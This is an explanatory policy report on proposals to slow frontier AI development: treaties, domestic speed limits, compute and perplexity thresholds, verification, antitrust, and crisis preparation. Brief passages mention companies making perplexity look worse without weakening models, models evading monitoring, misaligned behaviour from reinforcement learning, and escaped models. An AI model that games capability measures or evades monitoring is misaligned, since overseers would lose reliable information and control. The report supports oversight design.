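A government that wanted to slow AI development today could start from a full draft treaty and several outlines of a domestic law. But developers disagree about what a limit should measure, no American agency has clear authority to stop a training run, and nobody has settled when a limit should end.

### A treaty with two thresholds

Scher and colleagues wrote the most complete design, the draft treaty of November 2025. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, and would work like this:

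1. The United States and China set up an Executive Council to run the agreement. Other powerful countries could join the council later.
2. Member countries find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site.
3. Members ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
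4. Members restrict research that would make general AI more capable or violations harder to detect.
5. Members respond to violations with sanctions and, if those fail, by disrupting the project.

The limit on chips is consistent with the limits on training. If an H100 usefully performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower training threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.

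The restriction on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues include it because better methods have reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit three years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 27 times as much computing to train today. They admit that nobody has the political will for the full treaty and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

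### Slower development instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project wants AI development to continue much more slowly. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" while several companies in several countries keep working toward superintelligence. Thomas Larsen of the project would spread the change over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

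That plan puts the international deal first. A month later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed four domestic limits that could come before it:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies could have to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Fixed shares of computing power, for example at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes.
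3. A ban on using a new model for AI research until some time after its training ends, perhaps nine months.
4. A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The proposed sequence starts with the pause, moves on to either the fixed shares or the nine-month rule, and ends with the risk ceiling. Under the sample shares, a company with a million chips could use only 50,000 for unpublished work on new models. Auditors would not have to judge whether a project really was safety research, because a company that has to publish a project's results gains little advantage from it.

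Lifland and colleagues like the risk ceiling best in theory, with a limit such as 1% existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11% over a year. They warn that risk estimates are subjective, so incompetent or malicious officials could misuse them. They call the whole set of proposals tentative and worked it out in less than a week.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei outlined his five elements on November 30. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post:

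| Element | What the law would require | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | Narrower duties in California |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block releases and training | Voluntary tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of an employee | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
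| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one | Anthropic's 14-day experiment |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security | No agreed levels |

Embedded evaluators are the furthest along. The idea is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff. In his September essay, Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, because they could watch how a company trains its models as well as test the finished products. About a month later, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports, according to the company's update, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of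 embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, these evaluators depend on the companies' consent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason to give evaluators legal powers, which Amodei also wants.

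The speed limit is simple to write, but its effect depends on how long each wait lasts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks a 14-day wait would hardly slow AI development. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the start of recursive self-improvement and the level of AI he fears. A 14-day wait for each would add 12 weeks, and the legal wait Amodei proposes would add 12 to 18 months. The nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues would add up to four and a half years. The real delays would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

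### What should a limit measure?

Computing power is the traditional choice because chips are easier to count than abilities. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and California later used the same threshold in its law. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's chief architect disclosed in December (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)), so a limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered them. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would ban new runs the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

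OpenAI's leaders would rely on perplexity instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki 2026), publishes OpenAI's own figures and proposes a common limit, based partly on perplexity, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

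*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that the companies' figures are not directly comparable. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in 16. If one model splits the word into two tokens, its perplexity per token is 4, because 4 × 4 = 16. If the other splits it into four, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicts the word no better. Measuring per character on the same text would solve this problem.

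It would not solve the problems that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea, but he showed how much perplexity can miss because it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

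Kaplan also thinks companies could easily make their models' perplexity look worse without weakening the models. Limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that models with downloadable weights improved 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large slowdown, though it would disappoint people who want a halt.

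A short emergency limit could avoid the dispute over how to measure AI ability by stopping all training at the few leading companies. Officials need a good measure mainly for limits that let some training continue.

### What the United States and China could check

Skeptics think a deal has to wait for chips that can prove what they are computing without revealing secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) answers that people could do the job now through "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, and question staff. Together with the methods in the draft treaty, this would cover a good deal:

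| What to check | How | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Production and sales records from the few leading chip suppliers | Smuggling after sale |
| Existing chips and data centers | Declarations, satellite images, electricity use, intelligence | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Training runs at known companies | Inspectors, job records, code | Work that staff keep out of the records |
| What a chip is computing | Inspectors on site | No proven device that protects secrets and withstands tampering by a government |
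| Research on new methods | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | New ideas may leave few traces |

The weak point is that inspectors who read a company's code would learn its methods. AI Frontiers compares them with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's nuclear warheads, but those inspectors could do their job without learning how to build a warhead. Khrushchev's suspicion that inspectors would be spies would be easier to justify with AI.

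AI Frontiers replies that the secrets leak anyway, through job changes, bribery and hacking. This may persuade a government that is behind in AI, but the leading company's owners would probably rather improve their security than let the other side inspect their sites. Limits that inspectors can check without reading code, such as a shutdown of whole training sites, should be easier to agree on than detailed rules about what a company may teach its models.

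China has more of the domestic rules and institutions a slowdown would need than the United States does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a flexible system of compulsory registration and testing that Chinese regulators built over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. But those rules mainly cover services offered to the public, and the models that matter most for recursive self-improvement may never be released outside the company that built them.

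### Antitrust law and presidential power

A company that slows down alone breaks no antitrust law, but if competitors agree to slow down, a court could treat the agreement as a cartel that restricts output. Good intentions are not much of a defense. An engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. The chatbot subscribers who sued the companies in September would have to prove that the companies had an agreement, and the companies' public support for the same idea is weak evidence of one. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together. Still, a lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about any meeting.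 Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

Existing law may offer a way for AI companies to agree on limits. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used it during COVID-19 for an agreement on medical supplies, which was not ready until August 2020, five months after the national emergency began. Nobody has tested whether an agreement to limit AI would qualify.

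A compulsory limit on AI training needs stronger legal authority. Biden based his reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, and Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. An order to report a training run is much easier to defend in court than an order to stop one, so a president who tried to stop one without Congress would probably face a lawsuit within days. A statute would provide the authority and also solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

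### The bills in Congress

Congress has not passed such a statute. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI safety bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording of that provision (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

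Amodei's November outline is much stricter. He wants licensed testers and the power to block training, and Lotz reports that he also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes his view that complying with the new law should not protect a company from liability for harm. But the outline is not a bill, and Amodei has not said how capable a model must be before the thresholds apply.

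Amodei also supports three export bills aimed at China: MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. They would not slow American companies. The Chip Security bill, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location, which could also help inspectors under a treaty.

Time is short for all of these. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bills, but they can revise them for a Congress that the Democrats won.

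### Seven components

| Component | State | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Partly ready | Full draft treaty, outlines of a US law | A US text with agreed thresholds |
| Measurable limit | Partly ready | Computing power, waiting periods, a complete stop | A shared measure of ability |
| Verification | Partly ready | Chip records, satellites, human inspectors | Access rights, tamper-proof monitoring |
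| Institution | Partly ready at home, missing abroad | Embedded evaluators, Chinese regulators | A US agency with power to block training, a joint body |
| Legal authority | Missing for a compulsory US limit | Congress's power to pass a law | The law |
| Trigger for starting and ending | Missing | General conditions and suggested milestones | Tests that tell officials when to act |
| Plan for the time gained | Partly ready | Research agendas, staff moves at one company | Binding commitments and a schedule |

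The trigger for ending a slowdown is the least developed part. Under the draft treaty, restrictions could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed on their methods. Nobody has specified how many years or how many experts. Pachocki suggests waiting for a successor to today's main monitoring method, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning. This condition is more concrete, but developers would still have to agree on when a successor worked well enough.

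The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to keep AI under control lack time more than chips, energy or capital. Some of that work could start at once. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and is moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). AI Frontiers proposes that companies use the time gained from a slowdown to make models harder to trick into misbehaving and to isolate them better during training. But only the proposal by Lifland and colleagues would require a company to devote a fixed share of its computing power, 25%, to safety.

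The speed limit on recursive self-improvement is probably the closest of these ideas to being adoptable. Congress has the authority, the rule fits on a page, and evaluators already inside two companies could help check compliance. Drafters would still have to define a "significantly more capable" model and decide what counts as using it for research.

### A president who wants a six-month limit

Suppose a US president decides tomorrow, December 6, 2026, to seek a six-month stop to training models more capable than today's best.

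| Within a week | Within months | Does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges by the leading companies to stop such training | A law that makes the stop compulsory | A measure of ability that all the companies accept |
| An order telling agencies to collect data on chips and training | Evaluators with full access at every leading company | Chip monitoring that a government could not defeat |
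| A request to Congress, with a short bill | An antitrust defense under the Defense Production Act | An international body to run inspections |
| A proposal to China through the new AI dialogue | A joint count of chips and an agreement on inspectors | An agreed test for resuming |

The pledges could be as short as the one-page accord that six companies signed in September, and would be no more binding. Each company would need to make its pledge to the government separately to reduce the antitrust risk. Lifland and colleagues think the government could go beyond pledges and require companies to slow down today, with almost no preparation. They are right that this needs little new technology, but the president would still need the legal power to impose it.

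If the companies signed on December 13, their pledges would expire in mid-June 2027. Congress passed the bank rescue in 13 days but took two years to act on a recommendation for reporting cyberattacks. Without a sudden crisis, the pledges could easily expire before a law passed or Chinese inspectors arrived. The president would therefore do well to ask for the law and the talks in the same week as the pledges.

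### Would China gain?

Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If these estimates are right, a six-month limit could use up most or all of the lead.

Lifland and colleagues answer that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and stops for six months. If China keeps its full speed, the lead shrinks to three months. If China loses a third of its speed, it makes four months of progress and the lead shrinks to five. It is plausible that China would slow down, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce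 a frontier model and asks whether the United States could pace progress by itself.

The argument is strongest for short limits. After a year or two, Chinese companies would have learned what they could from the last American models and would rely on their own research. Scher and colleagues think even a joint US–China halt would last only a couple of years before a third country caught up, unless both countries enforced it worldwide.

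AI Frontiers expects China to accept mutual inspection if the United States slows down first and a crisis frightens both governments. China might instead prefer to catch up before agreeing to anything, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own bomb.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* is more pessimistic about any treaty because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries now have them, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, so the treaty may have done a lot of good. But Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it first. By that standard, an AI treaty would fail if even one violator succeeded in building it.

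## Whether and how to seed slowdown proposals before a crisis

Congress can pass a short law in two weeks, but chip monitoring, access rights for inspectors and a test for resuming training would take much longer to prepare. People who want a slowdown could work on those parts now, before any government asks for them. The argument for seeding of this kind has four premises:

1. A crisis or an election may suddenly make governments willing to slow AI, and their willingness may fade within months.
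2. Officials who act in such a period rely heavily on existing proposals.
3. Some parts of a workable slowdown take longer to prepare than the willingness lasts.
4. Preparing those parts early does less harm than lacking them when governments want to act.

If all four are true, somebody should prepare slowdown proposals before there is political demand for them.

The evidence that officials reuse existing text is fairly good. The 1986 nuclear conventions contain whole passages copied from earlier guidelines, though the 2008 bank rescue shows that a list of options can be enough for a simple law. Preparation time depends on the measure. Companies could sign six-month pledges within a week, so seeding those pledges would add little. A treaty with inspections could need years of work. Whether governments will ever want a slowdown is a guess, since the July 2026 incident moved companies more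 than states. The premise about harm is the most disputed.

### How likely is a proposal to be ready in time?

A simple model can only illustrate how much the length of preparation matters, because nobody has measured the numbers in it. Suppose policy windows open at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, and a proposal needs *T* more years of work. The proposal will be ready for the first window if no window opens during those years, which has probability e^(−*rT*).

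If a window opens every two years on average, *r* is 0.5, and a proposal that needs one more year of work has a 61% chance of being ready for the first window. The chance falls to 22% if the proposal needs three years, close to the median lead time of the 21 ideas compared earlier. At nine years, about the lead time of the Montreal Protocol, it is 1%.

Missing the first window matters less if others follow. Suppose a proposal takes *T* years to become ready, a slowdown stops being useful after *H* years, and windows open at random at a constant average rate of *r* per year. If *T* is less than *H*, the chance that at least one window opens between those two times is 1 − e^(−*r*(*H* − *T*)).

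| Work remaining | Ready for the first window | Ready for some window within 20 years | Within 5 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | Over 99% | 86% | 63% |
| 3 years | 22% | Over 99% | 63% | 0% |
| 9 years | 1% | Over 99% | 0% | 0% |

People working on a slow problem such as acid rain can miss a window and expect another. Fast AI progress shortens *H*, which removes that second chance, but it might also produce alarming events more often. If windows came twice a year instead of once every two years, a proposal that needed another year of work would have only a 14% chance of being ready for the first window, but a 98% chance of catching one within three years.

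The model is too pessimistic in one way, because windows can stay open for a while. Congress passed its incident reporting law fifteen months after the SolarWinds breach. If every window lasted that long, a proposal with three years of work remaining would have a 42% chance of being ready before the first one closed. The model also treats elections too simply, since their dates are known in advance. A ready proposal may still fail. Supporters of deposit insurance had bills ready for the panics of 1893 and 1907, but neither panic produced a federal guarantee.

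### Agreements drafted in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), the Chatham House study of how crises can lead to cooperation, gives the most detailed advice on preparing for an AI crisis. It recommends that governments keep "off-the-shelf" agreements ready. Countries would settle the core duties, wording and general approach to compliance in the draft. The remaining parts would be modular, so governments could choose those that suited the crisis and amend them later. The agreements would use existing enforcement bodies where possible.

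Governments may find it easier to negotiate such a text when there is no crisis, because agreeing on a draft does not oblige them to sign it. Chatham House suggests postponing the hard questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and national sovereignty until countries approve the agreement and bring it into force. But most of the dispute over a slowdown is about those questions. The World Health Organization's members similarly postponed the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement, and eighteen months after adopting it they still cannot sign it.

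The other recommendations cover what governments and companies should be able to do once a crisis starts:

- Governments would have emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance. They could demand data quickly and impose temporary limits on operations, subject to review by courts.
- AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would have a formal role in a crisis. Allied countries would share rapid-response teams.
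- Senior officials would have private channels to each other, and companies would have emergency channels to governments.
- Countries would agree on "red lines", or unacceptable levels of risk, and on what happens when someone crosses one.
- Developers would build shutdown switches into their systems.
- Countries would investigate incidents jointly and rehearse their response in exercises.

Some of this needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI.

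Most items on the list would help with any serious AI accident, whether or not a government wanted slower development. The emergency powers are the most relevant to a slowdown. Conditions defined in advance could supply the trigger that current slowdown proposals lack, although governments would still have to agree on those conditions.

### Planning for a crisis that nobody predicted

A plan for one expected crisis may fit the next one badly. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate how easily people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this failure to argue that governments should plan around what they must be able to do, instead of around the likeliest threat. Their method works like this:

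1. Collect scenarios that differ as much as possible. The pilot used 28, covering loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats.
2. List the capabilities a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model.
3. For every scenario, ask whether a capability would help, whether officials could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. Then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
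4. Choose a rule for ranking the capabilities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability applies, has at least a middling effect and does not have severe side effects.

The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The main exception was a rule that counted only decisive effects, under which mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models qualified in 32%. Governments could therefore start on coordination before they agree about which risks matter most, but they shouldn't expect coordination alone to end a crisis.

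In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail completely. A slowdown could have the same weakness, because an accurate count of chips achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on a violation.

These results are very tentative, since the researchers did the ratings themselves and no capability had more than two raters. But the first steps they recommend require few resources. A government would name a lead institution for each type of crisis, then check whether that institution has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

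In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock try to persuade people who dislike strict rules. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within about ten years. They think the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, especially with sensible governance, but that nobody yet knows the best rules. Governments need years to build the ability to regulate well, so Winter and Bullock want them to begin now with reporting duties, whistleblower protection, staff who can test models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

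More than four years after Congress passed the US law on cyber incident reporting, most companies still have no duty to report, which supports Winter and Bullock's point about time. Their approach depends on officials recognizing the need for stronger rules early enough to use what they have built. Winter and Bullock also argue for preparation in general, since they want to avoid overregulation in the short term.

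### Reaching the people who write the law

Gabsherm thinks useful AI proposals already exist but reach too few of the people who would need them in a crisis. Advocates should spend years getting to know congressional staff, whom members of Congress often trust more than outside experts. Their proposals should be short enough to serve as the starting point for a negotiation and sound enough to survive technical scrutiny. They should also circulate a clear account of the problem, because otherwise companies and the press will supply one. The AI industry is far ahead in this work, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists.

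Gabsherm calls this a hypothesis and concedes that the proposals behind the bank rescue, the incident reporting law and the PATRIOT Act all came through relationships inside government. The consumer bureau is better evidence that outsiders can succeed, since Elizabeth Warren started with a magazine essay, though she also needed a sympathetic administration.

Some people in AI policy also prepare for a "February 2020" moment, named after the last weeks before COVID-19 took over politics. An organization picks the one to three AI crises it considers most likely and writes a checklist of what each person would do in the first days. It updates the checklist twice a year and looks for tasks it would regret not having finished. Some organizations reportedly found this kind of planning useful after the Hugging Face incident. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the response was small and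 nobody has compared these organizations with ones that had no checklist.

### Is political will the real bottleneck?

Many people who lobby for AI safety think the field has enough proposals and too few politicians willing to act on them. The long waits in other fields support this view. More drafting would have done little for the comprehensive test ban or an American carbon price. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that in September 2026 company leaders were rallying behind slower development while policymakers were still struggling to agree.

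But slowdown proposals also lack legal authority and an agreed measure. A proposal's design can also change how much political will it needs. Diplomats got a nuclear test ban in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, and Congress reduced opposition to sulfur limits by giving utilities free emission permits. Advocates should therefore favor drafting work that answers a likely opponent's objection. Another general report on why AI is dangerous would do less to make a slowdown adoptable, though it might help with political will.

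### Can early advocates damage their own cause?

According to *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, officials in Washington are happy to discuss unusual ideas. But if someone asks for help passing an idea far outside the Overton window and doesn't seem to realize how hard that is, officials stay friendly but decide the person is not serious and stop listening to their later suggestions. The essay recommends publishing predictions and proposals, letting unsuitable moments pass, and returning with a binder of policies when a predicted crisis arrives.

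A reader of the essay replied that officials usually cooperate with people who admit they are trying to shift the Overton window slowly. If so, advocates can show officials a draft and ask what is wrong with it, without demanding a vote. This is safer than keeping the proposal private until a crisis, because a proposal no official has seen has not gone through what Kingdon calls "softening up". The risk of looking eccentric has probably fallen since 2023, now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI support some limits.

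*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes wider damage from pushing for rules early. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, safety advocates sought binding rules on AI systems that did not exist yet. Companies could see the costs immediately, while the benefits lay in the future. Warnings about AI-assisted pathogens led some officials to see the danger as more urgent than later evidence supported, which hurt the advocates' credibility. After SB 1047, a California safety bill, was defeated, its opponents remained organized. Leicht would have focused on building AI safety institutes, which met much less resistance.

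Later events only partly support Leicht's argument. California passed a narrower transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, so the earlier defeat did not prevent regulation. The institutes were also less secure than they looked, since the American one came out of a reorganization with a narrower mission, as gabsherm notes. Leicht says his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly.

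### Rules for the wrong technology

A proposal drafted too early may be designed for AI systems that nobody builds anymore. The US reporting threshold of 2023 would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, because training them took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Rapid progress therefore creates a dilemma for drafters, because it leaves them less time to prepare but also makes their work more likely to go out of date.

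Drafters can partly keep a proposal from going out of date by separating its lasting rules from those that will need revision. An inspector's right to enter a data center, a company's right to appeal and the duty to stop training on a valid order should remain useful for years. Numerical thresholds will not last as long, so a draft can leave them to an agency or council that can revise them. Members of the Montreal Protocol can revise its cuts in this way, but the Environmental Protection Agency had no power to revise the sulfur cap.

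Revising proposals often and in public also helps. Lifland and colleagues published their domestic proposals early to start a discussion and hoped to have a better-tested version within a few months.

### Warnings that fail to change policy

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear warning will come in time. They think a rogue superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive, so a survivable disaster would come from a weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might argue that the world needed smarter AI for defense.

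Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory accident as its cause. The United States did ban federal funding for the most dangerous experiments, but only in July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began.

They wrote before the Hugging Face incident, and the response to it was somewhat better than their account would suggest. The incident contributed to OpenAI's training pause and Amodei's change of mind, but no government adopted a limit on development.

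Yudkowsky and Soares still favor preparation. They observe that American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. People ready to stop the race to superintelligence might similarly use a minor AI disaster. The example is disturbing because it also shows that a prepared group can get a country to respond to a crisis with a policy that has little to do with it.

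A proposal that can pass in ordinary politics, as sulfur permits did, is worth having even if no usable warning ever comes, while one that needs a crisis would then be worthless however early it was written. This is a reason to have bills ready for the new Congress in January 2027 instead of saving them for an emergency. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) likewise urged governments to use UN meetings in July 2026 to begin building an international AI agency.

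### Crises that lead to acceleration or state control

A frightening event can make a government want more of a technology. The United States answered Sputnik by creating a space agency and speeding up its missile programs. If Chinese AI were involved in a large cyberattack, American officials might decide they needed a bigger lead. Proposals for that response already exist. Winter and Bullock cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the government will eventually have to stop private work on transformative AI and run an "AGI Manhattan Project."

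Those rival plans would exist even if nobody drafted a slowdown, so the objection is mainly a warning against raising alarm without making a specific request. But it also applies to some of the tools for a slowdown. A government that wanted to take over AI development would find a list of every large chip cluster and a legal power to halt companies very useful. Chatham House wants courts to check emergency powers for this kind of reason. Drafters could go further and make any halt apply to the government's own projects.

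### The PATRIOT Act and the danger of ready-made proposals

Critics of the PATRIOT Act say officials used a crisis to pass measures they already wanted. Two days after the September 11 attacks, the Senate approved an antiterrorism amendment with new wiretap powers after about 30 minutes of debate. Senators had received the text half an hour before the debate began. Wong (2005) reports in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* that the Senate had already passed nearly half of the amendment's provisions a year and a half earlier.

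Meanwhile, Justice Department lawyers asked prosecutors and investigators around the country for ideas. They collected fifty proposals, most of which had been put forward before. Many came from the 1996 antiterrorism legislation, including roving wiretaps, which follow a person instead of a particular phone. The department sent Congress a draft on September 19 and wanted it passed within days. President Bush signed the final act on October 26, 45 days after the attacks.

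James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, called the Justice Department's draft "a wish list of a lot of things they always wanted", quoted in PBS NewsHour's *Ashcroft Urges Swift Passage of Anti-Terrorism Bill* (2001). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published the department's *Mobilization Against Terrorism Act of 2001 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2001) with a note saying its detail proved officials had kept the bill ready for some time. Wong's account suggests instead that lawyers quickly assembled a new bill from old parts. Global Issues' *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11* traces several of the most disputed parts to the Reagan administration, when Congress rejected them on constitutional grounds.

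An earlier rejection doesn't make an idea bad, as deposit insurance shows. The later use of Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, is stronger evidence against the Patriot Act. From 2006, the National Security Agency relied on it, with a secret court's approval, to collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies.

In 2014, the chairman of a federal privacy board told Congress that the section did not authorize this program. The board had found no terrorist threat to the country where the program clearly changed the outcome of an investigation (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of the analysis. Congress postponed the section's expiration date twice while the program was running.

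The misuse of one section doesn't settle whether the whole act was worthwhile, but people drafting emergency limits on AI should take it seriously. Vague wording that looks harmless in a crisis can support a program that legislators never debated, and an end date offers little protection if legislators renew the law without asking how officials have used it. A slowdown bill could require a public report on its use before any renewal. Its drafters should also publish the text well before a crisis, so that opponents have time to find its faults.

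### What is worth preparing without agreement on a slowdown?

Some preparations would be useful even to people who want AI development to continue at full speed:

| Preparation | Use without a slowdown |
|---|---|
| Incident channels between companies, governments and allies | Faster response to escaped models and AI-assisted attacks |
| A lead agency for each type of crisis | Less confusion about who may act |
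| Verification tools, such as chip location and secure monitoring | Enforcing export controls and checking any future AI agreement |
| Draft emergency text with court review and an end date | A narrower law than Congress might write in a panic |

Incident channels are the easiest to agree on. The United States and China have already announced one, and it requires neither country to give up any capability. Draft text is the most disputed item in the table. An opponent of a slowdown might prefer a careful draft to an improvised one, but might also reasonably fear that a finished bill makes a slowdown more likely. Verification tools raise the same fear to a lesser degree, since they remove one of the main arguments against a treaty.

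Other work makes sense only for people who want a slowdown, and the kind of work depends on how long they think the slowdown should last. Lifland expects alignment to need many years, so he has reason to develop an international treaty and to campaign for a pause now. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which makes a domestic speed limit more useful to him. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon, and thinks the danger is small, would not want a slowdown of either length.

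People who disagree about whether and how to seed slowdown proposals could still work together on verification. Tamper-proof chip monitoring may take longer to develop than any draft law, and a government could not create it in a crisis by passing a bill.
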